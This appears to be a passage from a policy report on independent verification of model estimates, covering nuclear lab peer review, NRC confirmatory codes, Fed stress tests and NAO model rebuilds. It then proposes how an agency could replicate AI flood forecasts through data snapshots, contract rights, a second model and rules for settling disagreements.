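That study, the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), describes the current system, which the laboratories' directors and NNSA set up in 2008 and Congress later funded. Each laboratory forms teams to assess the other's weapons. A team builds its own computer model of the weapon, runs it with its own codes, and reports to the director of the laboratory responsible for that weapon. The two laboratories also use different equations of state for plutonium, which relate the metal's pressure to its density and temperature. Similar results from both teams are therefore unlikely to be due to a quirk of one code, and the teams look for the cause when their results differ.

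The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* gives the teams access to all the data from underground tests and from inspections of stockpiled weapons, so they start from the same evidence. Nobody can repeat the old tests, so sharing the records makes sense, but a faulty measurement from the 1970s could mislead both laboratories. The law also requires each director to appoint a "red team" to challenge the assessment, including experts from the other design laboratory and from Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts.

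*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) gives the timetable at Los Alamos. Four Livermore teams assess the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads. They send preliminary reports in April and July, brief the Los Alamos director in August and deliver written reports in December. The director has to sign an assessment letter by September 30, before the written reports arrive. The letter summarizes the Livermore teams' findings, and the President forwards it to Congress, so a director cannot easily keep serious criticism inside the laboratory.

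Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that each laboratory still formally reviewed the other's weapons as part of the thirtieth annual assessment, in fiscal 2025.

### What the reviewers found

Much of this work is secret, so the public record of errors is short. The National Academies found few reviews that led to a major change of course. They also found no clear case in which reviewers missed a problem, but that is weak evidence because, without nuclear tests, a mistake that both laboratories missed could stay hidden for decades.

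In the clearest success, a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error that Sandia's own reviews had missed. The error was in a safety signal in the system that arms and fires a warhead, and the Air Force made changes to reduce the problem. In another case, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much the aging of plutonium mattered. Someone with experience of nuclear fuel but not of weapons suggested a better way to study it, which both laboratories adopted.

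These two cases support the complaint that reviewers trained in the same field have the same blind spots. A decade earlier, a congressional committee with a similar concern had wanted experts who had never been part of the weapons complex to help review NNSA's spending needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Complex Reconfiguration* (2006). At Los Alamos and Livermore, roughly a quarter of weapons-related reviews now include someone from outside the complex.

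Outsiders could not do the whole job, though. In 1996 and 1997, two teams independently reassessed the W76 warhead, and each had to study its design, test history and inspection record in depth, which few people without weapons experience could have done. People trained in different places can also still make the same mistakes, as students at two universities did in Knight and Leveson's programming experiment.

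The National Academies suggest that much of the benefit of a review comes before the reviewers arrive, because designers find their own mistakes while preparing to explain their work. If that is right, the number of errors that reviewers catch understates the value of the review.

A second calculation can also expose a disagreement without settling it. Peercy told Congress that the two laboratories' models give different answers, which leaves open which one is right. The laboratories did resolve some long-standing differences over plutonium by checking how well each laboratory's approach fitted the data.

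### When rivals stop sharing

Competition can make people reluctant to show a rival their unfinished work. In the 2000s, Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Each team criticized the other's design at a large meeting in front of officials from NNSA and the Defense Department. The criticism improved both designs, but it also left the laboratories with deep resentment toward each other and a mistrust of NNSA that persisted in 2015. Congress canceled the program before anyone built a prototype.

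The annual assessments avoid most of this. The teams share their methods and results, no funding depends on the outcome, and the findings go first to the director who asked for them. Current and former directors told the National Academies that having no winner or loser was an important reason the system succeeded. They helped create the system, so they may be inclined to praise it, but the contrast with the warhead competition makes their explanation believable.

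Staff and managers move between Los Alamos and Livermore, and NNSA has encouraged the two laboratories to share codes and methods. Some observers told the committee that this much cooperation could compromise the laboratories' independence. The committee recommended that the laboratories keep separate design capabilities and continue to use different approaches.

AI could become another shared source of error. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which researchers from all three weapons laboratories share, was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. One planned use was studying plutonium aging, a subject on which separate views had been valuable. The announcement does not mention the annual assessments. But if analysts at both laboratories ask the same model how to interpret an experiment, they may accept the same wrong answer, even if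 their physics codes remain separate.

The reviewers' experience is also disappearing. In 2015, the National Academies expected that within about a decade nobody at the laboratories would have hands-on experience of weapons design and nuclear testing. They proposed regular competitions in which teams would design and build a prototype that would never enter the stockpile. Jill Dahlburg, who co-chaired the study with Peercy, compared the skill to cooking, which people learn better in a kitchen than from a recipe. However, Peercy acknowledged that some of the report's outside reviewers did not fully support its conclusions, and the Academies keep the reviewers' comments confidential.

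Designers have more real work now than they did then. Livermore is developing the W87-1, the first modern warhead whose parts will all be new, and Los Alamos is designing the W93. But NNSA says many of its science facilities are decades old, according to a recent GAO review.

### A regulator with its own reactor codes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. A plant's owner has to show, among other things, that emergency cooling would protect the fuel if a pipe broke. The NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* describes the agency's own computer codes, which its staff can use to test such claims. FAST calculates how the fuel behaves, SCALE and PARCS model the nuclear reaction, and TRACE models the flow of water and heat. MELCOR simulates severe accidents and the radioactive material they release.

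The two sets of results do not have to match exactly. The metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F. If, for instance, the owner calculates a peak of 2,050°F and the NRC gets 2,150°F, the plant meets the limit either way. If the NRC gets 2,250°F, its staff need to find out which assumption explains the gap. They can also vary the inputs to see which ones affect safety most, and focus the rest of the review on those.

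The NRC's data are less independent than its staff. It is working with the Department of Energy, the research institute EPRI and the fuel vendors to obtain the measurements it needs to model new fuels designed to better withstand accidents. It has also linked TRACE to BISON, one of the Department of Energy's codes.

Some of the codes are related too. TRACE stands for "TRAC/RELAP Advanced Computational Engine," and the company that analyzed the Maine Yankee plant's safety used its own version of RELAP5, called RELAP5YA. An owner and a regulator can therefore use differently named programs that inherited some of the same approximations, as climate modelers often do.

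### Maine Yankee

The NRC cannot use its codes to check an analysis that its staff never receive. *Response to OIG Event Inquiry 96-04S Regarding Maine Yankee* (Thompson, 1997) gave the commissioners a task group's account of how this happened.

In January 1989, the NRC approved the program RELAP5YA for analyzing small pipe breaks at Maine Yankee, subject to conditions. That May, the plant's owner said by telephone that it would use the program for its next load of fuel. The NRC's project manager accepted this and closed the matter in a letter. But the owner did not apply the program to the plant until 1993, did not submit the results for review and failed to meet five of the conditions.

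In July 1989, the NRC had let the plant raise its maximum output to 2,700 megawatts of heat, based on an older analysis. NRC staff did not learn about the problems until December 1995, when someone anonymously alleged that the company had knowingly done inadequate analyses to support the power increases. The NRC sent a team to investigate and, a month later, limited the plant to 2,440 megawatts, about 10% below its licensed maximum.

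The NRC's inspector general found that staff had repeatedly relied on the owner to follow the rules. One former project manager had avoided taking notes of conversations with the company and destroyed any that existed. When the agency later investigated, it had to depend on the company's records.

Part of the problem was that the NRC had reviewed RELAP5YA separately from its use at a particular plant, when it normally reviewed the two together. A sound program can still give a misleading answer if someone applies it wrongly. The task group then looked at power increases at other reactors and found that the reviews varied widely in depth. It saw no immediate danger but wanted the NRC to confirm the reviews' conclusions.

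Reactor vendors have caught some errors in computer models that the regulator had already approved. According to the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*, most vendors found mistakes in their own emergency-cooling programs during internal audits, and these mistakes significantly affected the models' predictions. After Westinghouse found one in its LOCTA program, a commissioner asked for a detailed investigation of how such errors arise, which the NRC published. One remedy was to run different programs on the same standard problem, which makes an odd result easier to notice.

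The regulator's own capacity can also fall behind. At a 2005 meeting, members of the NRC's advisory committee supported the TRACE project but worried about how long it was taking to contribute to safety and licensing decisions. They had seen several cases in the previous three years when a verified code could have helped.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

In its annual stress test, the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much large banks would lose in an imagined recession. The banks supply detailed data on their loans and investments, and the Fed's estimate helps set each bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold. A bank whose own model predicts smaller losses cannot use that result instead.

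The Federal Reserve long kept many details of its models private. In October 2025, it asked for comments on the models, how it designs the recession scenarios, and the 2026 scenarios (Federal Reserve, 2025). According to *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, the published material covers the equations, variables and assumptions, and the reasons for them.

Secrecy makes it harder for banks to exploit errors in the Fed's models. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 4% in a recession, but the Fed's model predicts 5% for one and 3% for the other. A bank with $50 billion of each has a predicted loss of $4 billion, which is correct. If the bank learns how the model works and moves everything into the second kind, the predicted loss falls to $3 billion while the real one stays at $4 billion. Banks that knew the model might also copy it for their own planning, and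 their estimates would then contain the same errors as the Fed's.

Publication, on the other hand, lets outsiders discover that 5% and 3% are wrong. Neither banks nor university economists can properly check a secret model. The case for publication seems stronger, provided the Fed watches for banks moving into assets whose risks its models underestimate and keeps improving the models.

The pressure for change came largely from the banks under review. Hintze (2026), in *Fed's Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as 'Step in the Right Direction'*, notes that the biggest banks had long sought disclosure. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, regretted that the Fed had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable. Trade groups, including SIFMA (2026), then filed a joint response to the proposal. The banks' pressure could be an early sign of capture, in which a regulator starts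 to serve the companies it supervises, or a legitimate complaint about models that nobody outside the Fed could examine. It would be easier to tell which if the Fed published how each comment changed the models and whether the changes raised or lowered the estimated losses.

For now, the test has less force because a bank that does badly in it will not have to hold a larger buffer as a result. The Fed completed its 2026 scenarios in February but voted to keep banks' existing buffers through 2027, according to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. The delay is reasonable, since the Fed may then calculate new buffers with models revised in response to the comments.

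### "Effective challenge" inside banks

Banks use many models of their own, for example to decide who gets a loan. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced 2011 guidance on controlling these models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another bank regulator, issued the same text as *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of "effective challenge," meaning critical analysis by objective experts. The challengers need enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Verification capacity similarly includes people and authority. Challengers work for the bank or a firm it hires, so they are less independent than the Fed's own modelers.

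The regulators expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before anyone has validated it, but the regulators suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

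The guidance covers conventional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as a neural network that predicts loan defaults. It excludes generative AI, including language models, and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, points out that the general rules on risk management still apply to these tools. If an AI agent writes an ordinary statistical model of loan losses, the guidance seems to apply to the model but not to the agent.

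An article in American Banker criticizes this for leaving bankers to work out many questions about AI themselves, especially about AI agents. The regulators planned to ask for public input on these questions, and in July 2026 CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

Banks also buy models from suppliers that may not share the code, data or method. The regulators expect a bank to learn what it can about the design and to compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes. This comparison works for ordinary credit losses, which a bank sees every month, but much less well for losses in a rare crisis.

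### Auditing a model by rebuilding it

Britain's National Audit Office has gone further than most auditors. The tax authority, HMRC, has a complex model that simulates North Sea oil and gas activity and estimates how closing down fields affects two taxes. The auditors wrote their own version in the programming language R and compared its results with HMRC's, instead of inspecting the model and testing samples of its calculations.

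On the ladder of checks in the first section, this is a rewrite of the code, so it probably cannot reveal a mistake in HMRC's data or basic method. The auditors went further by adding an uncertainty analysis that varies several inputs at once across thousands of simulations. They say many of the models they audit have no comparable analysis.

The auditors say the work gave them more confidence in the estimate, but they do not name any error that it exposed. They have found errors elsewhere, including the £800 million error mentioned in the first section. The NAO's *Quality assurance of models* lists the weaknesses they keep finding across government: poor data, unrealistic or overoptimistic assumptions, and too little testing of different scenarios. A rebuilt model with a good uncertainty analysis helps most with the third, but someone has to examine the evidence behind the inputs to address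 the first two.

The Government Actuary's Department offers a similar service to other public bodies. Its *Model quality assurance* (2024) describes work for Reclaim Fund Limited, which collects money from dormant bank accounts and passes part of it to charities and social enterprises. The actuaries confirmed that the fund's model followed its specification, then built their own "challenger" models to test the overall result and individual parts. They also reviewed whether staff had properly explained the uncertainty to the board.

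### Is the second analysis worth its cost?

Duplicating an analysis takes skilled people away from other work. Each weapons laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews a year. Smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome replaced the intensive W76 exercise of the 1990s. The National Academies concluded that the benefits of keeping independent capabilities probably outweigh the additional cost, but gave no figure for either.

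There is some evidence that a second analysis can save money. Sandia told the committee that its review teams had saved more than $1 billion in the B61-12 bomb program by finding a way to reuse parts. However, Sandia formed those teams to look for savings, so the figure is weak evidence of the value of checking a safety calculation. The NAO's experience is more relevant. Its auditors found that once they had a working copy of the HMRC model, their checks were quicker because they had automated the process. Most of the expense of a rebuild comes at the start, and auditors have many chances to recover it if a department uses the model every year.

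An institution can also vary how thoroughly it checks each case. Sandia sets the rigor of a review by the complexity and risk of the work, and the NRC treats its own calculations as one tool that staff may use. This saves money, but somebody has to decide which cases need a full check, and at Maine Yankee the project manager decided that a telephone call was enough.

Paying for a check can also give the party under review some influence over it. The Government Actuary's Department charges clients for its work, and they can choose not to commission a review. The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but those companies cannot withhold payment over a result they dislike. The NAO reports to Parliament, which funds it, and departments cannot turn its auditors away. A legal right of access and a duty to report to someone besides the party under review therefore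 seem to protect a reviewer more than the source of the money does.

Neither protects against staff who trust the company too much. An anonymous insider exposed the Maine Yankee case, and the NRC's inspector general then investigated the agency itself. Agencies that check AI estimates will similarly need a way for a supplier's employees to report problems and someone to review the agencies' own work.

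The table compares the arrangements. None of the accounts gives a cost for the second analysis, so it lists who pays instead.

| Second analysis | Data | Method | Code | People | Who pays | Errors named in public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos and Livermore | Shared test and inspection records | Separate | Separate | Separate laboratories, but staff move between them | Congress | None from the mutual assessments; a British reviewer found a mathematical error at Sandia |
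| NRC | Partly from vendors and the Department of Energy | Separate calculation | Own codes, some with common ancestors | Regulator's staff | Mostly license holders, through fees | None from its own calculations; an anonymous allegation exposed Maine Yankee |
| Fed stress test | From the banks | Separate | Separate | Regulator's staff | The Fed | None |
| Effective challenge | Usually the bank's or supplier's | Varies | Sometimes unavailable | Bank's staff or hired experts | The bank | None |
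| NAO rebuild | Probably HMRC's | Same, with added uncertainty analysis | Rewritten | External auditors | Parliament | None from the rebuild; an £800 million error in another audit |
| Government Actuary's review | Client's | Challenger models | Separate | Another government department | Mostly the client | None |

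## What would an agency need to replicate an AI estimate?

Suppose an agency buys flood forecasts from a company and evacuates a valley when the forecast chance of a dangerous flood rises above 1%. The company's machine-learning model is usually accurate, but the agency wants to be able to replicate the estimate independently. To do that, it would need six things.

| Part | Failure it guards against | Basis |
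|---|---|---|
| Dated data snapshots | Tests that use corrections nobody had at the time | Strong evidence |
| Contract rights to code, weights, training records and past outputs | The supplier changes or withdraws the model, and nobody can rerun it | Judgment, with supporting cases |
| A simpler second model with a different method | Both estimates are wrong for the same reason | Evidence that similar models fail together; judgment on how simple to make it |
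| Computing power held apart from the supplier | One outage stops both the forecast and the check | Judgment |
| Scheduled exercises without the AI | Staff forget how to make an estimate | Experiments in other fields; judgment on how often |
| Published disagreements | Teams settle a difference in private and outsiders learn nothing from it | A few good cases |

### Snapshots

On each forecast day, the agency should store the river and rain readings as they stood, the weather forecast the model received, the estimate itself, and an exact definition of the event. The best evidence for this comes from Bracher and Funk, who could explain Google's apparent 11% improvement only because others had kept dated records.

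The agency also has to decide in advance whether to score estimates against the first published figures or the final revised ones. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) illustrates why with two invented monthly series whose early figures contained errors that faded over 180 days. It compares a simple model that used later-revised history with one limited to the data available at the time. The first model's average error was 10% lower when scored against the final figures but 20% higher when scored against the first published ones. The data are artificial, so these percentages can't be applied to real rivers, but any agency that corrects its gauge readings could face the same problem.

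Snapshots are useful only if nobody changes them. An agency can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. The code changes if anyone alters even a single reading. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) includes a question about whether teams verify their data this way. For epidemic forecasters, an early version of a program called EpiBenchmark fetches and freezes dated data for scoring.

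### Contract rights

The agency can store its own inputs and the forecasts it receives, but it needs the contract to give it access to everything else. With the code and the weights (the model's fitted numbers), it can rerun an old forecast or try different rain data. It can use training records to identify which past floods were used to train the model and avoid treating them as a fair test. The company's archive of past outputs lets the agency score forecasts from before it became a customer.

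American rules give agencies some of this. The Office of Management and Budget directs how federal agencies buy technology, and its memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires them to have a process for keeping the components needed to operate and monitor an AI system available for as long as necessary. "Components" might include the model's weights, so a careful contract would list the weights by name. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, the memo also recommends terms on knowledge transfer and on moving data and models to another supplier.

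A contract should also cover updates. The Royal Statistical Society recommends that organizations define how they will test whether a new version matches the old one before it goes live. The flood agency could ask for several months' notice and a period in which both versions run in parallel. If the company refuses to hand over the model's weights, a neutral third party could hold a sealed copy and release it if the company fails, withdraws the version or faces an official inquiry.

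The second team's contract needs a clause on AI use. The OMB memo does not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally, and it lets agencies decide when to require disclosure. A consulting firm that the agency hires for an independent estimate could therefore use the same AI that produced the first estimate, and the agency would receive matching estimates that were not independent.

An agency also needs people who can use these rights. The National Audit Office, working with auditors in Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Germany, warned that public bodies without their own specialists may take on a model they don't know how to maintain.

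### The second model and its computer

The second model could be a set of equations that estimates the river's rise from soil moisture and upstream gauges. A hydrologist should be able to check it line by line and run it in an afternoon. Dudley and Eisenberg advise favoring models that add different information, so the second model should, where possible, take its rain forecast from a different source than the company's model.

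A simple model will not always be less accurate than an AI model. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model was consistently best. In the earlier seasons, when teams forecast doctor visits for flu-like illness, statistical models generally beat both mechanistic and machine-learning ones. That advantage did not hold consistently once teams began forecasting hospital admissions, and AI has improved since. Still, the earlier results are a reason to test a simple model before dismissing it.

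Because the AI is usually accurate, staff will be tempted to adjust the second model until the two agree. Each such adjustment makes the second model less independent, so staff should tune it only against river gauge readings.

The argument for separate computing is mostly common sense. If both models run in one company's data center, a single failure there can stop both. The agency needs only enough capacity to run the second model and a stored copy of the AI before the deadline, not enough to train the AI. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* includes a related question about plans for failures in a supplier's infrastructure, but nobody seems to have studied how much spare capacity a forecasting agency needs. The agency could find out by timing a full run.

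### Exercises and publication

An exercise with the company's AI service switched off would provide that timing. Staff would receive the snapshot from a past day and produce an estimate by the usual deadline. Some exercises could include planted errors. Mental skills can fade within months and nobody knows how much practice hydrologists need, so twice a year is a reasonable starting guess. If the estimates get worse or take longer, the agency should practice more often.

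When the two models disagree in real use, each team should file a time-stamped number before the teams talk to each other, as suggested earlier for the asteroid centers, and the agency should publish both. The CDC (2026) already does something like this for flu, plotting its own Pyrenew model's forecasts alongside those of outside teams. The flood agency should also publish each team's reasons, because a forecast of a rare flood may never be tested, and a later reviewer may have only the reasons to judge.

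### How many experts are enough?

Suppose each expert has a 15% chance of leaving in any year and a successor needs three years of training. The chance that a given expert leaves within three years is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. If departures are independent, the chance that everyone has left before a new recruit is ready is 0.39² ≈ 15% for a team of two and 0.39⁴ ≈ 2% for a team of four.

A budget cut can remove every expert at once, so their departures can't be assumed to be independent. It can also freeze hiring, which stops successors from starting training, and the experts who remain may leave because of the extra work. Those who stay may have no new data to work with. After the CDC's cuts, dozens of its regularly updated databases stopped receiving updates, according to Scientific American's *A ‘shadow CDC’ is scrambling to fill gaps in public health data*.

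The last column below adds an invented 5% yearly chance of a cut that eliminates an agency's whole team, on top of ordinary departures.

| Experts | Chance that all leave within three years, departures independent | With a 5% yearly risk of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| One | 39% | 47% |
| Two | 15% | 27% |
| Four in one agency | 2% | 16% |
| Two in each of two agencies with separate budgets | 2% | 7% |

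The risk of a budget cut alone is 14% over three years (1 − 0.95³), so hiring more people in one agency can't bring the total risk below that. Dividing the same four people between two agencies more than halves the total, to 7%. This assumes that the two budgets are separate, which they may not be if one legislature sets both. Placing the second group at a university or a neighboring country's weather service would be safer. Sharing staff also suits small agencies, and the Royal Statistical Society suggests pools of specialists that serve several regulators.

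### Rules for a disagreement

One morning the AI puts the chance of a dangerous flood at 0.5%, and the second model puts it at 4%. The agency must act above 1%. If officials start arguing then about what to do with two numbers, they may still be arguing when the road floods. The asteroid centers agreed in the middle of the 2024 YR4 alert that their estimates should cross 1% together. An agency can settle four such questions beforehand:

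- **What size of gap triggers a review?** One reasonable rule is to start a review when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, or when one is more than three times the other. A ratio works better than a difference in percentage points, because 40% and 43.5% are also 3.5 points apart and would lead to the same decision.
- **How long can it last?** If the flood could arrive in three days and an evacuation takes two, the review must end within a day.
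- **What happens if the time runs out?** Here, the evacuation begins unless the review has found a specific fault that explains the higher number.
- **Who decides?** The official with the legal power to order an evacuation decides, or a named deputy. Neither should be responsible for either model.

The factor of three is a judgment call. An agency with a few years of stored forecasts could instead choose a ratio that triggers no more reviews than its staff can handle.

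In the case above, both conditions for a review apply. The staff first confirm that the two numbers refer to the same place, flood level and dates. Then they run the second model on the company's rain forecast. If its estimate drops to 0.7%, the difference comes from the rain forecasts, and the staff can look at other weather models. If it stays near 4%, the difference comes from how the models calculate the river's response, and someone should check the soil and the upstream gauges. The staff can also run the stored copy of the AI on the second model's rain forecast, if the contract allows it.

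Suppose an evacuation costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion in losses. Those figures are what make 1% a sensible threshold, since 1% of $1 billion is $10 million. Let q be the chance that the second model's figure is the right one. The overall chance of a flood is then

0.5% + 3.5% × q

This exceeds 1% when q is above one-seventh, or about 14%. Doing nothing therefore beats evacuating only if officials are more than 86% sure that the AI is right. The AI's record on dangerous floods will nearly always be too short to justify that much confidence.

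Acting on the higher number means evacuating at once, which is simple and quick and protects people if the AI has missed something. As a permanent rule, though, it would cause many false alarms. If the true risk were 0.5%, the agency would evacuate the valley 200 times for each real flood, compared with 25 times if it were 4%, and residents might stop leaving. A single overly pessimistic model could also trigger an evacuation.

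A plain average gives 2.25%, so the agency would evacuate in this case too. But if the agency gives the second model a weight of only 10% because the AI is usually better, the average is 0.85% and it would not evacuate. The decision therefore depends on the weight, which amounts to another guess at q. Averaging can also hide useful information. If only the second model accounts for an open dam, as in the earlier example, the agency should correct the AI's input instead of averaging the two results.

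Waiting for data is worthwhile if the data will arrive soon and the delay does little harm. The table gives the average total cost, in millions of dollars, assuming that one more day of measurements would show which figure is right.

| Choice | q = 10% | q = 20% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8.5 | 12 | 22.5 |
| Evacuate now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait a day, if a late evacuation prevents 90% of the losses | 5.9 | 6.8 | 9.5 |
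| Wait a day, if a late evacuation prevents 50% of the losses | 7.5 | 10 | 17.5 |

For example, at q = 20%, the day's data have an 80% chance of supporting the AI's estimate. If they do, the agency doesn't evacuate, and its expected loss is $5 million. Otherwise it evacuates late, which costs $10 million and leaves a 4% risk of $100 million in losses that it can no longer prevent, for an expected total of $14 million. The average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 14 = $6.8 million.

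Waiting looks best in most of these cases, but that assumes another day of measurements will bring the two models closer together, and it may not. The time limit and the default are there in case the models still disagree. Officials can reduce the harm from delay by taking cheap, reversible steps during the review, such as opening shelters and moving hospital patients.

### What European law requires

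The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, including some used in critical infrastructure. These duties have not started because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives delays in technical standards and national supervision as reasons.

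According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the rules on human oversight will apply to critical infrastructure from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says that systems in use before the 2027 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to make their existing systems comply.

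Many forecasts, including those of epidemics and asteroids, fall outside the infrastructure rules, which cover only digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For the rules to apply, the AI must also be a "safety component," and a government must have formally designated the organization using it as a critical entity. The same program can therefore be high-risk at one utility and unregulated at another. Under the amendment, whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider gives it.

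The European Commission published draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Act Update* that the guidelines are not strictly binding, but expect them to influence regulators. In the examples on the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, an AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water is high-risk, but one that warns a grid control room of a coming outage is not, because it only adds to the operator's options. Forecasts of grid imbalances are also excluded, even though the Commission accepts that a bad forecast can affect grid stability.

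Some systems are hard to place on one list or the other. An AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about stability is on the high-risk list, while one that detects anomalies for an operator to check is on the other list. A company could probably describe the same product either way.

For systems that qualify, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. *Article 26* requires organizations using the AI to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Providers also have documentation duties.

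These duties are useful, but an overseer can meet them by watching a screen and knowing how to turn the system off. Article 14 requires two people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, and even then both may look at the same match. Article 26 requires organizations to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An operator that kept logs for only six months could have deleted its records of the Spanish blackout of April 2025 before the final report came out the following year.

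### American and British guidance

A second OMB memo from April 2025 sets rules for American agencies' own use of AI. It counts AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect health, safety or critical infrastructure. A federal flood model that triggers evacuations would probably qualify. Agencies must test such a system before using it, monitor it, train its operators and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe. They must stop using a system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements but must normally publish a summary of the reasons.

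Two provisions fall well short of replication. The first requires someone at the agency who did not help develop the AI to review its impact assessment, a document about the system, but not to recalculate an estimate. The second lets an agency that cannot get the code, model or data test the system by sending queries and looking at the answers. This can reveal wrong answers in the cases someone thinks to try, but it would not show that the company had tested its model on floods that were in the training data.

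The Federation of American Scientists says the memo's flexible approach makes consistent implementation harder. The purchasing memo exempts national security systems. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers contracts for large language models, so it wouldn't apply to a neural network that forecasts rivers. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it. GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that suppliers must provide documents describing training and test scores.

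Britain's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on September 8, 2026, is a starting point for project teams. It has good questions about in-house expertise, license terms, whistleblowing, and whether the people responsible have the authority to get information and make changes. A team could answer all of these well without anyone producing a second estimate.

The toolkit's scoring method also suits everyday project risks better than catastrophes. Teams rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them. Any event with a probability below 5% gets a 1 for likelihood, so a rare catastrophe scores 5 (1 × 5), the same as a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1). Teams can add weights, but an agency that used this scale for its floods would give 0.5% and 4% the same likelihood rating and miss the disagreement.

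The Royal Statistical Society wants regulators to have the power to make companies generate new evidence about how high-risk AI performs. This would help an agency replicate an estimate, because it could demand a rerun on a snapshot of its choice. The agency would still need its own second model to check whether the rerun was right.

### Cost, secrecy and security

Staff are likely to be the largest expense. Suppose the team and its computers cost $2 million a year. In the flood example, evacuating at a true risk of 4% saves $30 million on average compared with doing nothing, so the team would pay for itself if it corrected one such mistake every 15 years. It would not pay for itself if it only checked forecasts used to decide how many sandbags to order. An agency with little money should start with snapshots and stored outputs, which are cheap and impossible to recreate later. The laboratories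 and regulators that already pay for second teams reserve their most thorough reviews for the most serious cases.

Companies will object that handing over weights and training records exposes trade secrets. Some may raise their prices or decline to bid, and the agency could end up with a worse forecast. As a compromise, agency staff could run tests on the company's premises without taking a copy. This protects the trade secrets, but the agency would give up running the model on separate computers and would depend on the company for access during an emergency. The agency could demand full rights only for models that can trigger a catastrophic decision by themselves, and accept less for the rest.

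The security objection is the most serious for power grids. Every extra copy of a model or network map is another target for thieves, and a published disagreement about a weak substation could guide an attacker. Such details should go to a reviewer with security clearance immediately and to the public only after repairs.

Delaying the release of an estimate can tempt people to edit the record. An agency can guard against this by publishing a hash of each sealed estimate on the day the teams file it, then releasing the estimate later so that anyone can confirm it matches. The sealed file should include a long string of random characters. Otherwise, an outsider could work out the estimate by hashing every likely percentage until one matches.
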